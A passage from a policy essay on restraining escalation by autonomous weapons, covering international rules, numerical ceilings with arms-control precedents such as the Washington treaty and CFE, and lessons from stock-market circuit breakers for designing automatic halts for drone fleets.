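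The ICRC proposes a similar pair of mechanisms for autonomous weapons that nobody can supervise and switch off in time. These weapons would need to destroy or neutralise themselves, with self-deactivation as a backup. The history of landmines suggests that this is not enough for every weapon. Even a mine whose mechanism works perfectly can kill people for a month before it destroys itself. Most states judged the 1996 rules too weak and agreed in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines altogether.

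A safe final state is also harder to choose for an armed boat than for a mine. If the boat is programmed to sink itself, the navy can lose an expensive vessel to a faulty timer. If it switches off and drifts, as the Navy's boats did off California, a rival may collect it. If it blows itself up near a rival's ship, the ship's crew may well think they are under attack.

### What the written rules require

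US policy already includes some of these limits but doesn't set numerical values for them. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which Sari (2026) cites, requires designers to ensure that a weapon completes its attacks within a time frame and area that match its commander's intentions. A weapon that can't do so must break off the attack or get further input from its operator. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but the directive exempts several kinds that operators supervise, including weapons that defend unmanned vessels against other machines or equipment.

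Operators ashore could halt A's boats in the strait, so the boats might well have qualified for that exemption. The June 2026 memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, and that period ended in September, so a newer version may already be in force.

The UN expert group worked for three years on "elements" of a possible international agreement. Its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers all the limits described above. Under the draft, states should restrict the scale of an operation, including "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". They should confine weapons to "a defined perimeter" and "military objects". They should also ensure that weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner", contain mechanisms that destroy or disable them, or both.

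| Limit | Directive 3000.09 (January 2023) | ICRC proposals | UN draft (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of target | No general list | Military objectives by nature, never people | Military objects |
| Number of attacks | No specific limit | Limited | Limited |
| Area | As the commander intends | Limited, with no civilians present | Defined perimeter |
| Duration | As the commander intends | Limited | Limited |
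| Stopping | Break off or ask the operator if outside the limits | Supervision and timely deactivation, or self-destruction with a backup | Timely deactivation, self-destruction or both |

None of the three texts gives a figure for any of these limits, so a perimeter 500 kilometres across would still count as a defined perimeter. Leaving numbers out of general rules makes sense, because a sensible duration for a missile interceptor would be absurd for a minesweeper. But without numbers, each commander has to make the hard choice of where to set the limits, and an outsider would find it difficult to show that a commander had chosen badly.

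At the group's last session, which began on 31 August 2026, the chair suggested wording that left out the limit on the number of attacks. Norway accepted that the word "scale" already covered the limit, but wanted it restored because it gave concrete guidance. Nigeria and the ICRC also asked for its return. Israel objected to treating any of the listed measures as requirements. Its delegate called them practical tools that states may use where appropriate, and said that the United States and South Korea read them the same way.

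The convention's 128 parties agreed on the elements during the night of 4 September, according to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026). In *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed the agreement that human control and judgment are necessary to comply with the law, but reported that Russia, the United States and others had weakened the text, which no longer refers to predictability and reliability, or to the design and development of weapons.

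The loss of design and development matters for the sturdier limits, because only the manufacturer can easily build in a self-destruct mechanism or a separate device that blocks shots. A ground crew, by contrast, can leave missiles off a drone on the morning of a mission.

It is less clear what happened to the limit on the number of attacks. Human Rights Watch does not list it among the deletions, but the chair's summary, in a transcript from the preparatory committee of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, mentions only "relevant measures" for exercising control and judgment. At the same meeting, Panama regretted the loss of some practical guidance on how to apply them. Whatever their wording, the elements are not binding. Türkiye stated for the record before the adoption that they create no new legal obligations.

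### The November 2026 review conference

The next decision fell to the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the expert group works. The conference meets every five years and decides by consensus, so a few opponents can block a proposal that most members support.

Human Rights Watch reported that by September, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, including 70 of the convention's parties, a majority. The ICRC wanted negotiations in 2027. A joint statement by Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called for a mandate to negotiate a new protocol within one year.

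The United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines instead, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), which lists Israel and Russia as other opponents of binding rules. At the preparatory meeting, Russia's delegate had said that existing law fully applied, that there were no convincing arguments for further restrictions, and that each state should choose its own methods of control. The American delegate had praised the expert group's work and asked for more time to examine how existing law applies.

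On 21 November the conference agreed to spend two years developing an instrument. Anews reported that the expert group will also recommend its legal nature, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* adds that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate one straight away.

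Supporters could still take the talks elsewhere, as happened with landmines in the 1990s. They would probably get stricter rules that way, but a treaty without the United States, Russia and Israel would not bind some of the armed forces most likely to use these weapons.

### Whether limits meant for civilians also restrain escalation

UN General Assembly resolution 80/57 mentions both escalation and a lower threshold for conflict, and the ICRC lists escalation among the dangers of autonomous weapons. But the ICRC derives its proposed limits from rules about whom and what an army may attack and how much harm to civilians it may risk. Some of these limits restrain escalation much better than others.

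Limits on the number of attacks help with both problems. In the earlier example with a reply ratio of 1.2, the 20 exchanges that the drones started had about one chance in 1,900 of all dying out without intervention. If each drone carries two missiles and the same share of them hit the rival, the drones start ten exchanges and the chance rises to about one in 43. With one attack per authorisation, they start five and the chance is about one in seven. The odds are still bad because the limits reduce the number of exchanges that the drones start but do little to change how the rival reacts to each attack.

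Limits on target types can make escalation more likely. Warships and military radars are military objectives by nature, so the ICRC's rule would permit attacks on them. They are also the targets whose loss is most likely to provoke a government, especially if the ship has a crew or the radar gives warning of nuclear attack. A commander worried about escalation would want a different list, perhaps one that allowed a patrol boat to fire only at incoming missiles and small unmanned craft. The ICRC's rule would allow such a list but does not require it.

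Area limits that protect civilians can also raise the risk of escalation, because they tend to push weapons out to the open sea or other empty places, where rival patrols meet. To reduce that risk, a navy would instead keep its armed boats out of disputed waters, or a set distance from the other side's vessels. This is politically harder than keeping away from ferries, since a government that holds its boats back may appear to be giving up its claim.

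The law of armed conflict also applies only once there is an armed conflict. There wasn't one in the strait at 2:10 a.m., and the mistake that mattered came before the first shot. During the September talks, Bangladesh's delegate argued for a broader reference to international law, partly because the law on when states may use force could also be relevant. The adopted text instead narrowed the scope to humanitarian law alone, according to Human Rights Watch. Patrols in a crisis therefore depend on the limits in each navy's own rules of engagement, which are usually secret and so give the other side little reassurance.

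The danger also grows with the size of the force, because these limits apply to each weapon or mission. If each drone carries two missiles, a fault in software shared by 20 drones could cause at most 40 wrong attacks, but the same fault in 500 drones could cause 1,000.

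## Limiting how many autonomous weapons each side holds or deploys

A fault shared by 500 drones does less damage if only 50 of them are flying. A limit can apply to the weapons a state owns, those it has deployed in one area, or those running the same software at the same time. A government that fears a surprise attack will care most about how many weapons its rival owns. The harm from an accident like the one in the strait depends on how many boats are on patrol that night and how many of them share the same fault, not on how many are in storage.

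### Fewer drones in the area

Suppose the owner of the 20 drones may deploy only ten. A shared fault then causes 10 × 4 = 40 wrong attacks in eight minutes instead of 80, or a total of 60 instead of 120 if nobody can intervene.

If the rival accepts the same limit, the risk of an accident should fall further, because two boats have to meet before one can misread the other. Cutting the number of boats on each side of the strait from twelve to six reduces the possible pairs of opposing boats from 144 to 36. Actual meetings would probably fall by less, since navies tend to patrol where the other side does.

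Limiting the number of drones weakens the defence. Against the 60 explosive boats in the earlier example, ten drones have only one missile for each boat, so about 12 boats get through instead of two or three.

### Mixed software

An owner who needs all 20 drones could run one team's program on ten of them and another team's on the rest. A fault in one program would then cause at most 40 wrong attacks before the operators stop those ten drones, and the other ten would keep working. The operators would also have a reason to halt all 20 if one group classified a vessel as a warship and the other classified it as a ferry.

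But now two programs can fail. If each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing on any mission, about one mission in 500 has 40 bad attacks, where previously one in 1,000 had 80. The average number of bad attacks stays the same, but the risk of escalation may rise. With a reply ratio of 1.2, the smaller failure starts ten exchanges with the rival, and the chance that all ten die out is only about one in 43. The smaller failure is therefore almost as likely as the larger one to start a fight that spreads, and it happens twice as often. Mixed software limits the worst case, but an owner who mainly fears starting a fight at all would do better to deploy fewer drones.

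Different programs also tend to share errors. In a 1986 experiment, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students independently write 27 versions of a program that decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Across a million test cases, the versions failed together far more often than they would have with independent errors. Two classifiers trained on similar photographs of ships would probably make some of the same errors too.

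A cheaper option is to install each update on half the fleet and wait a month before updating the rest. This keeps a new fault out of half the boats while the navy looks for it, though it does nothing about old faults. It also needs no treaty, which is an advantage because a rival would have great difficulty checking what software the boats run.

### Battleships between the wars

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons. The five navies scrapped or cancelled dozens of ships. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, say that a primary motive was to avoid a costly arms race. The treaty had no verification provisions, and Scharre and Lamberth suggest that its signatories may have expected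 to see for themselves what the others were building.

The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but did not limit how many each navy could build, so the navies competed in cruisers instead. In 1930 Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to limit their cruiser fleets as well. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving the Washington treaty, and the tonnage limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

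A ceiling on large unmanned warships would invite the same response. If it covered ships over 20 metres long, navies would order many 19-metre ships.

### Tanks in Europe

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed in 1990, is the closest precedent for counting large numbers of weapons. It set equal ceilings on the weapons each alliance could hold between the Atlantic and the Urals. NTI explains that some of the ceilings included a lower limit on weapons in active units, and the rest had to stay in designated storage sites.

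| Weapon | Ceiling for each alliance | Most allowed in active units |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 16,500 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 27,300 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 17,000 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | No separate limit |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | No separate limit |

The treaty also limited where armies could put their tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery, with the tightest limits in the centre of Europe and special ones on the northern and southern flanks. The Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty* reports about 6,000 inspections and more than 52,000 weapons reduced by 2008. Graef's *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* reports that states destroyed, converted or moved between 50,000 and more than 70,000 weapons to comply, depending on the period.

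Some of these reductions would have happened without the treaty. By January 2007 its NATO members held 61,281 of the weapons it limited, about 60% of the number it allowed them, because the Cold War was over and they did not want more tanks. In 2026 states do want more armed drones, so a ceiling on them would be harder to keep.

The Warsaw Pact dissolved before the treaty entered into force. Russia objected to the flank limits, which restricted where it could station weapons on its own territory, and exceeded them even after the other parties relaxed them in 1996. It still stayed within its overall totals, according to the Arms Control Association. In 1999 the parties agreed a revised treaty with national limits, but NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its forces from Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in November 2023, and the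 NATO members then suspended their participation.

Graef still calls the treaty a great success and thinks any successor will have to cover uncrewed systems. But the flank limits are a discouraging precedent for a disputed strait. Russia resented limits on where it could put tanks inside its own borders more than limits on how many it could own, and a government that claims a strait may feel the same about limits on its boats there.

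### Clubs in the Himalayas

India and China agreed in 1993 to reduce their forces along their disputed border. Three years later they listed the weapons they would limit, including tanks, large guns and missiles, but left the ceilings "to be mutually agreed upon" and never agreed on any. Gokhale (2023), in *Stabilizing the Border*, finds no sign of serious talks on reductions after 1998. One obstacle was the terrain, which makes it harder for India to bring up troops and supplies, so India would not accept equal numbers. The two governments could not agree on what else "mutual and equal security" might mean.

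The border nevertheless stayed fairly calm until 2013. In *Stabilising the Line of Actual Control* (2023), Hooda, a retired Indian general, attributes this to the restraint of both armies, regular meetings between local commanders, and patrols that withdrew peacefully when they met. The 1996 agreement also restricted firearms. When Indian and Chinese soldiers fought in the Galwan Valley in June 2020, at least 20 Indians and four Chinese were killed, but nobody fired a gun. International Crisis Group's *Thin Ice in the Himalayas* (2023) describes the nail-studded clubs some soldiers carried as a way around the firearms rule.

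The CNAS report of 2024 attributes the absence of gunfire to agreements to reduce weapons along the border. It seems to me that the rule about shooting deserves the credit instead, because that rule held and the armies had not agreed on any numerical reductions. By late 2023, each side had 50,000 to 60,000 troops in the area. The breakthrough of October 2024, which Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes, was again an agreement about patrols, and India announced in December that the troops had fully disengaged.

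So the India-China case is evidence for rules of conduct and says very little about ceilings, because there were none to test.

### Counting drones

Ukraine's security council said in January 2026 that the country could build more than 8 million FPV drones a year (*Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year*, 2026). These are small drones, often carrying explosives, that a pilot steers through a live video feed. More than 160 companies make them. Eight million a year is about 22,000 a day, more than the number of tanks the European treaty allowed an entire alliance.

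Estimates of actual output vary widely. TechRadar's *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque et veut devenir le premier fabricant mondial* puts Ukrainian output at about 4 million aerial and naval drones in 2025 and 5 to 6 million in 2026. In UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026), a serving soldier and former member of parliament expects 8 to 9 million FPV drones alone. The defence ministry's purchases are growing faster than either estimate would suggest. According to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026), deliveries by October were almost 3.7 times those in the same period of 2025. Outsiders cannot determine Ukraine's output to within a few million drones even though Ukraine has every reason to advertise it, so an inspector's count of drones that a government wanted to hide would be even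 less accurate.

TechRadar reports that Russia makes 1.2 to 1.8 million drones a year, but the estimate comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which is not a neutral source. China makes about 2 million, mostly simple civilian models. It would be hard to leave civilian drones out of a treaty, because soldiers can arm them and military drones use many of the same motors, cameras and batteries. But to count them, inspectors would have to check even the shops that sell toy drones.

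Small drones are also easy to move unseen. In June 2025, Ukraine hid 117 of them in lorries, had the lorries driven close to Russian air bases, and used the drones to attack the bombers there. Russia failed to find these drones on its own territory before the attack, so it probably could not count the drones stored in Ukraine.

A pilot chooses the target for most of the drones in these figures, so they are not autonomous weapons. A ceiling on autonomous weapons would have to distinguish them from remotely controlled ones, and often only the software differs. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, warned that if a weapon can already find and track targets while it waits for a person's order to fire, making it fully autonomous could be as simple as flipping a software switch. A navy could declare ten autonomous boats and 90 remotely controlled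 ones, pass an inspection, and convert the 90 the same day.

### Checking each attack afterwards

Gubrud and Altmann, writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and other experts, considered it virtually impossible to prove that a weapon has no autonomous mode. They proposed to check whether a person had ordered each attack. They wanted a ban on autonomous weapons, with narrow exceptions for defences against incoming missiles and shells, but a ceiling would need some similar check on the weapons outside it. Their system would work roughly as follows:

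1. The operator's console records what the operator sees, the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands. The operator and the commander each hold a physical key that identifies them, and the weapon will not work without the keys.
2. When the operator orders an attack, a device computes a hash of the record, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the record. It stores the code with the time. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its design is public.
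3. A second glass box on the weapon logs the time of firing and receives the code from the console.
4. Inspectors from an international organisation collect the codes on regular visits. The codes reveal nothing about tactics, and the state keeps the records themselves.
5. If another state alleges that a weapon attacked on its own, the accused state produces the record. The inspectors check that it matches the code and that the order came before the shot.

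This would show that somebody gave an order, though not that they had looked properly at the target. It would also require every remotely operated weapon to be registered and regularly inspected, which is feasible for 90 armed boats but not for millions of drones that each fly once. A state could also keep an autonomous mode switched off for years, with perfect records, then turn it on when war began.

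That last weakness is serious for a treaty meant to prevent surprise attack, but much less so for one meant to prevent accidents, because a mode that stays off in peacetime can't start a fight by mistake.

Gubrud and Altmann also thought that a state would struggle to hide the large trials that a powerful autonomous weapon needs. This is less reassuring now than it was in 2013, because developers can do much of the work in simulation and both armies in Ukraine can test the rest in the war.

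### Where a ceiling has a chance

Scharre and Lamberth reviewed attempts to control weapons, from ancient bans on poisoned arrows to modern treaties. They conclude that success depends first on whether states want the limit. States weigh a weapon's military value, which matters most, against how cruel or destabilising they think it is. The limit must also be feasible, so states need a clear line between what is allowed and what is banned, the practical ability to comply, and some way to see whether others are complying. It helps if only a few states have to agree. Whether the agreement is legally binding seems to make little difference, and states comply mainly because they fear that if they stop, their rivals will too.

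Small drones are poorly suited to numerical limits in almost every respect. They are extremely useful, dozens of countries can build them, and nobody can tell by looking which are autonomous. Their designs also change too fast for a treaty's definitions to stay current. UA.News reports that Ukraine's defence ministry approved 1,526 new models of weapons and equipment in the first eight months of 2026, about six a day.

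Limits on large armed ships and aircraft are more promising. Scharre and Lamberth discuss one option, which is to limit features that others can observe and the owner cannot quickly change, such as size, endurance and payload, and to ignore the software. Several Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missiles, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads. Two navies could count every large armed ship built to sail without a crew, including those under remote control. Satellites can photograph ships of that size in dock, and a shipyard can't build hundreds of them quickly. Gubrud and Altmann argue that inspectors could easily recognise most unmanned vehicles because they have no room for a crew.

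Such a ceiling would also restrict remotely controlled ships, which governments want and regard as less dangerous. CNAS considers serious limits on unmanned craft unlikely because so many forces already use them and they have proved effective in combat. The ceiling would not cover autonomous weapons on crewed ships either. A destroyer with a crew of 300 could carry a hundred small autonomous drones without counting toward the ceiling.

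A limit on armed unmanned boats in one strait would be easier to monitor than a limit on whole fleets, because both navies already watch the strait. If each navy could keep six there, the other would have a fair chance of noticing a seventh. But four small missiles fit under a hatch, so it might not be able to tell whether that boat was armed, and the navies might have to count unarmed boats as well. The limit would also give little warning of an attack, because boats waiting 200 kilometres away could arrive in under three hours at 40 knots.

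### Cheats and fast builders

Lower ceilings make cheating more worthwhile. If each side may own 1,000 armed boats, a navy that hides another 50 gains an advantage of 5%. If each may own only 100, hiding 50 more makes its fleet 50% larger than its rival's, and in missile warfare the larger fleet usually wins. Lower ceilings would reduce the danger more, but they also need better inspections.

A ceiling on stocks also doesn't limit how fast each side can build more. Suppose A and B each hold 100 boats when their treaty collapses. A can build 100 a month and B can build 20, so after three months A has 400 and B has 160. B can foresee this, so it has a reason to refuse the treaty or to hide some boats while the treaty is in force.

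But without the treaty, A could have started building straight away. A ceiling protects the slower builder for as long as it holds. Japan was the slower builder in the 1920s, when American industry could easily have outbuilt it, but it still resented its smaller quota enough to leave the naval treaties. In 1940, with the limits gone, Congress authorised a 70% expansion of the US fleet.

Hidden stocks and factories matter less if the aim is only to prevent accidents in the strait, because boats kept elsewhere can't run into a rival's patrol. Bugos (2023), in *Arms Control Tomorrow*, expects that formal agreements on new military technologies could take ten years or longer, but thinks states could make unilateral declarations within five. A navy could announce tomorrow that it will keep no more than six armed unmanned boats in the strait. It would lose some protection if the rival didn't do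 the same, but it could send the other boats back within hours.

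## Designing automatic circuit breakers, and what stock markets show

Limiting the number of boats in the strait can't end a fight, and even six boats can start one. An automatic circuit breaker might stop the fighting, because it doesn't have to wait for an operator to notice that something is wrong. Stock exchanges have had such breakers since 1988. They have at times set the thresholds too high or too low, or fed the breakers the wrong data, and designers of breakers for weapons can learn from those mistakes.

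### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, investigated the crash with the futures regulator. The SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* states that share indices were already down more than 4% that afternoon when they fell another 5 to 6% within minutes. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the investigators' account, which begins in the market for E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

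1. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to make its sales equal 9% of the previous minute's trading, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.
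3. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, the high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that they traded more than 27,000, about 49% of the total, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading also added to the volume that set the pace of the selling program.
4. By 2:45:28, buyers were offering to take fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning. Software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading for five seconds.
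5. Trading resumed at 2:45:33. The price steadied and soon began to rise.

Many individual shares kept falling for several minutes. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below the 2:40 price, and a few shares sold for a cent. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

During the five-second pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed none of them. It then held an auction to set a new price. The timing suggests that the pause helped, but nobody can tell from one crash what would have happened without the pause.

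Kirilenko and colleagues also compared the high-frequency traders' behaviour during the crash with their behaviour on the three previous days, and found that their trading pattern did not change when prices fell. A circuit breaker designed to detect malfunctioning programs might not have triggered, because these programs, like the boats in the strait, were behaving roughly as they always did.

The stock exchanges already had a circuit breaker for the whole market, but it required a 10% fall, and the Dow Jones index was down only about 9%. Even a 10% fall would not have triggered it, because the rules allowed no halt at that level after 2:30 p.m.

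### Price bands and market-wide halts

In June 2010 the SEC approved a five-minute pause for any stock in the S&P 500 whose price moved sharply within five minutes. From June 2011 the rule covered all listed stocks. A single mistaken trade could set off a pause, because the rule checked the price only after the trade went through. Starting in April 2013, the exchanges replaced the rule with price bands, which the SEC's *Investor Bulletin* explains. The exchange blocks any trade more than a set percentage above or below the stock's average price over the previous five minutes. For most stocks the percentage is 5, 10 or 20, depending on their price. If a stock has averaged $100 and has a 5% band, it can trade only between $95 and $105. If the price doesn't move back inside the band within 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes.

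Price bands stop single bad trades while everyone else carries on. Market-wide halts stop all trading in shares:

| Fall in the S&P 500 since the previous day's close | Result |
|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| 13% | Another 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| 20% | No more trading that day |

The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes how the exchanges took 24 years to arrive at these numbers. In 1988 they set the first trigger at a fall of 250 points in the Dow, which was then 12%. They raised it to 350 points in January 1997, but share prices rose so much that by October this was a fall of only 4.54%. On 27 October a fall of that size halted trading for half an hour. After trading resumed, the Dow dropped another 200 points, and a second trigger closed the market for the day. SEC staff pointed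 out that the market had fallen as far on 11 earlier days since 1945 and that there was little sign of the disorder a halt was supposed to prevent. The exchanges then raised the triggers to 10%, 20% and 30%, which proved too high in 2010.

A fixed trigger for a fleet of drones could go out of date in the same way. Three suspicious attacks in an hour might be alarming for a fleet of 20, but routine for a fleet of 500 in heavy fighting.

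### Do halts calm a market?

On 24 August 2015, the price bands set off 1,278 trading halts. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of them were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds whose shares trade on an exchange. Those products averaged more than three halts each, while 80% of all exchange-traded products had none.

Some of the turmoil was real. Gerig and Murphy's *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* attributes the halts in funds to a surge in trading when fewer traders than usual were offering to take the other side. But the breaker also used a poor reference price. When a security had no opening trade, the exchange centred its price band on the midpoint between the opening offers to buy and sell, which was often skewed. According to a later SEC document, most halts occurred in securities with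 no trade in the opening auction. The exchanges changed the calculation in July 2016. The pauses may also have been too short. InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* quotes a market participant who said five minutes was not enough for the underlying markets to settle, so some funds halted again soon after they reopened.

The market-wide breaker had the opposite problem that morning and did not trip. The most heavily traded fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell 7.8%, past the 7% trigger, but the breaker uses the official index, which fell only 5.2%. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints the summary of an SEC research note that gives the probable reason for the gap. By 9:35 the New York Stock Exchange had opened only 38% of its companies in the index, and for the others the index still used Friday's closing prices, which were three days old.

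#### China's four-day breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. If the CSI 300 index of large companies moved by 5%, trading stopped for 15 minutes, and if it moved by 7%, trading stopped for the day (BOFIT, 2016).

Both triggers tripped on the first trading day, 4 January. Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016) reports that after the 15-minute halt, investors rushed to sell before the second trigger could lock them in, and the index's fall reached 7% within seven minutes. On 7 January the market closed for the day after 14 minutes of trading, according to the World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China’s stock markets?* (2016). The regulator suspended the breaker that evening. According to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), its spokesman denied that the breaker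 was the main reason for the slump but conceded that it had done more harm than good.

#### The magnet effect

Economists had predicted this kind of rush. Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, showed in a model that traders who expect a halt bring their trades forward, which can push the price towards the trigger. This is known as the magnet effect. Sifat and Mohamad (2020), in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, list 33 empirical studies, 21 of which found the effect, but call the evidence inconclusive. Many of the studies used only end-of-day prices, and most could not reliably estimate what would have happened without a breaker. For the events of January 2016, one study in their table found a magnet effect and another did not. More recently, Wang, Kim and colleagues, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers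 in China*, concluded that the halts had failed.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a model in which prices become more volatile as the market approaches a trigger. They tested it by using E-mini trades to measure how far the US market was from its next trigger at each moment between 2013 and 2020. The closer it was, the more prices swung and the more people traded, as the model predicts. This is better evidence than a count of halts, since it also covers days when the market came close to a trigger without reaching it. But a market that has just fallen 6% would probably be volatile even without a breaker.

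#### March 2020

As the pandemic spread, the S&P 500 reached the 7% trigger on four days:

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The MWCB Working Group found that the halts stopped trading in all of the more than 9,000 listed securities on time, and that price swings eased after trading resumed. It saw no magnet effect, because prices kept falling after each halt but never reached the 13% trigger. The working group consisted of exchanges advised by trading firms, so it had some interest in finding that the system worked. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, had a similar interest. Its researchers found that traders held back just before the halts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers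 Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility rose immediately after the market reopened, but that the halts brought buyers back to the hardest-hit stocks and seemed to stabilise the market overall.

Hui Chen, the 2024 paper's lead author, doubts that the halts were needed. In Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Chen says that the March data showed no obvious signs of a malfunctioning market. Prices were falling because a pandemic had begun, and a breaker that measures only the price halts trading whether the fall comes from bad news or from panic.

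On this evidence, a market-wide halt with widely spaced triggers does little harm and may help somewhat. In a volatile market, a halt that triggers after a small fall, with a second trigger just beyond the first, can make the fall worse. Circuit breakers therefore have a modest record in stock markets, though policy writers often present them as the solution to flash wars.

### What should trip a weapon's breaker

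The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, whose authors include an army battalion commander and a former bond trader, proposes an "escalation metric" for the whole conflict. It would combine factors such as growth in the number of combatants, the spread of fighting to new fronts and the variety of weapons in use. If the metric rose too quickly, every autonomous weapon and AI decision aid would pause or scale back offensive action.

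This metric would be slow for the accident in the strait, where the first boat sank a minute into the incident and the fighting spread north a minute later. The number of combatants would hardly have changed by then. A breaker for a patrol needs something that its own weapons can report within seconds:

| Trip condition | What it can catch | Likely cause of a false alarm | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
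| High rate of attacks | A runaway exchange, even if every weapon is following its rules | A real mass attack | Require approval for further attacks |
| Several unconfirmed attacks | A targeting fault in shared software | Smoke, jamming or a broken sensor | Halt the whole force |
| Conflicting identifications | A mistaken target, before the first shot | Ordinary disagreement between sensors | Block that attack |
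| Departure from the planned area | A navigation fault | False or jammed satellite signals | Halt that weapon |

An attack is unconfirmed here if neither a person nor a sensor with different software has identified the target as hostile. A second drone with the same software doesn't count as confirmation, since it would probably make the same mistake.

Using the rate of attacks as a trigger has the weakness that Chen saw in price triggers, because a real battle also produces a high rate. Chen recommends relying on direct evidence that the system has stopped working properly, and unconfirmed attacks are closer to that. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* makes a related suggestion for markets. In its model, a halt triggered by how violently prices are moving has less of a magnet effect than one triggered by how far they have fallen.

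Checking for conflicting identifications can prevent the first shot, but conflicts are too common to justify halting a fleet. The 20 drones in the earlier examples together classify 2,000 vessels a day. If a second program disagreed with the first about one vessel in 200, halting the fleet for each disagreement would mean ten halts a day. It makes more sense to block the single attack and let everything else continue, as a price band blocks a trade without halting the market.

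The designer must also decide what the breaker should do when information is missing. If jamming cuts off half the drones and the breaker counts only reported attacks, it will treat those drones as if they had stopped firing. The S&P index had the same kind of flaw when it included companies whose shares had not yet opened for trading. A breaker should treat a missing report as unknown and trip more readily as the number of missing reports grows, though an enemy could then use jamming to help trigger it.

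### Stopping the 20 drones

In the earlier example, the 20 faulty drones made ten wrong attacks a minute between them, or 80 before the operators stopped them.

Now suppose that a breaker halts every drone after the third unconfirmed attack, and that it takes 30 seconds to collect the reports and get the halt to the whole force. During those 30 seconds the drones make about five more attacks. In general,

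total attacks ≈ threshold + (attacks per minute × delay in minutes)

which here is 3 + 10 × 0.5 = 8, a tenth of the number without the breaker.

The figure of eight is an average for attacks that come at irregular times. If they come at random, the total exceeds 12 about once in 30 failures. If the fault makes all 20 drones fire in the same second, the breaker can't prevent any of those 20 attacks, only the next round.

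In a large force, the delay matters far more than the threshold. If 500 drones share the fault, they make 250 attacks a minute, and the same breaker stops them after about 128 attacks, 3 before it trips and 125 during the delay. Tripping at the first unconfirmed attack would prevent only two of these. To stop the drones after eight attacks, the breaker would have to reach all 500 within 1.2 seconds of tripping.

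One slow link in relaying a halt can add a lot to the total number of attacks. In March 2020 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange did not receive the stock market's automatic halt messages. Its staff learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped trading in the related futures by hand, about a minute late. Roughly 4,400 contracts were traded in the gap. If half of the 20 drones took their orders through a ship whose crew needed an extra minute to relay the halt by hand, those ten drones would make five more attacks, bringing the total to 13. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that had gone through after the March halts, but nobody can cancel a missile strike after it has happened.

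#### Choosing the threshold

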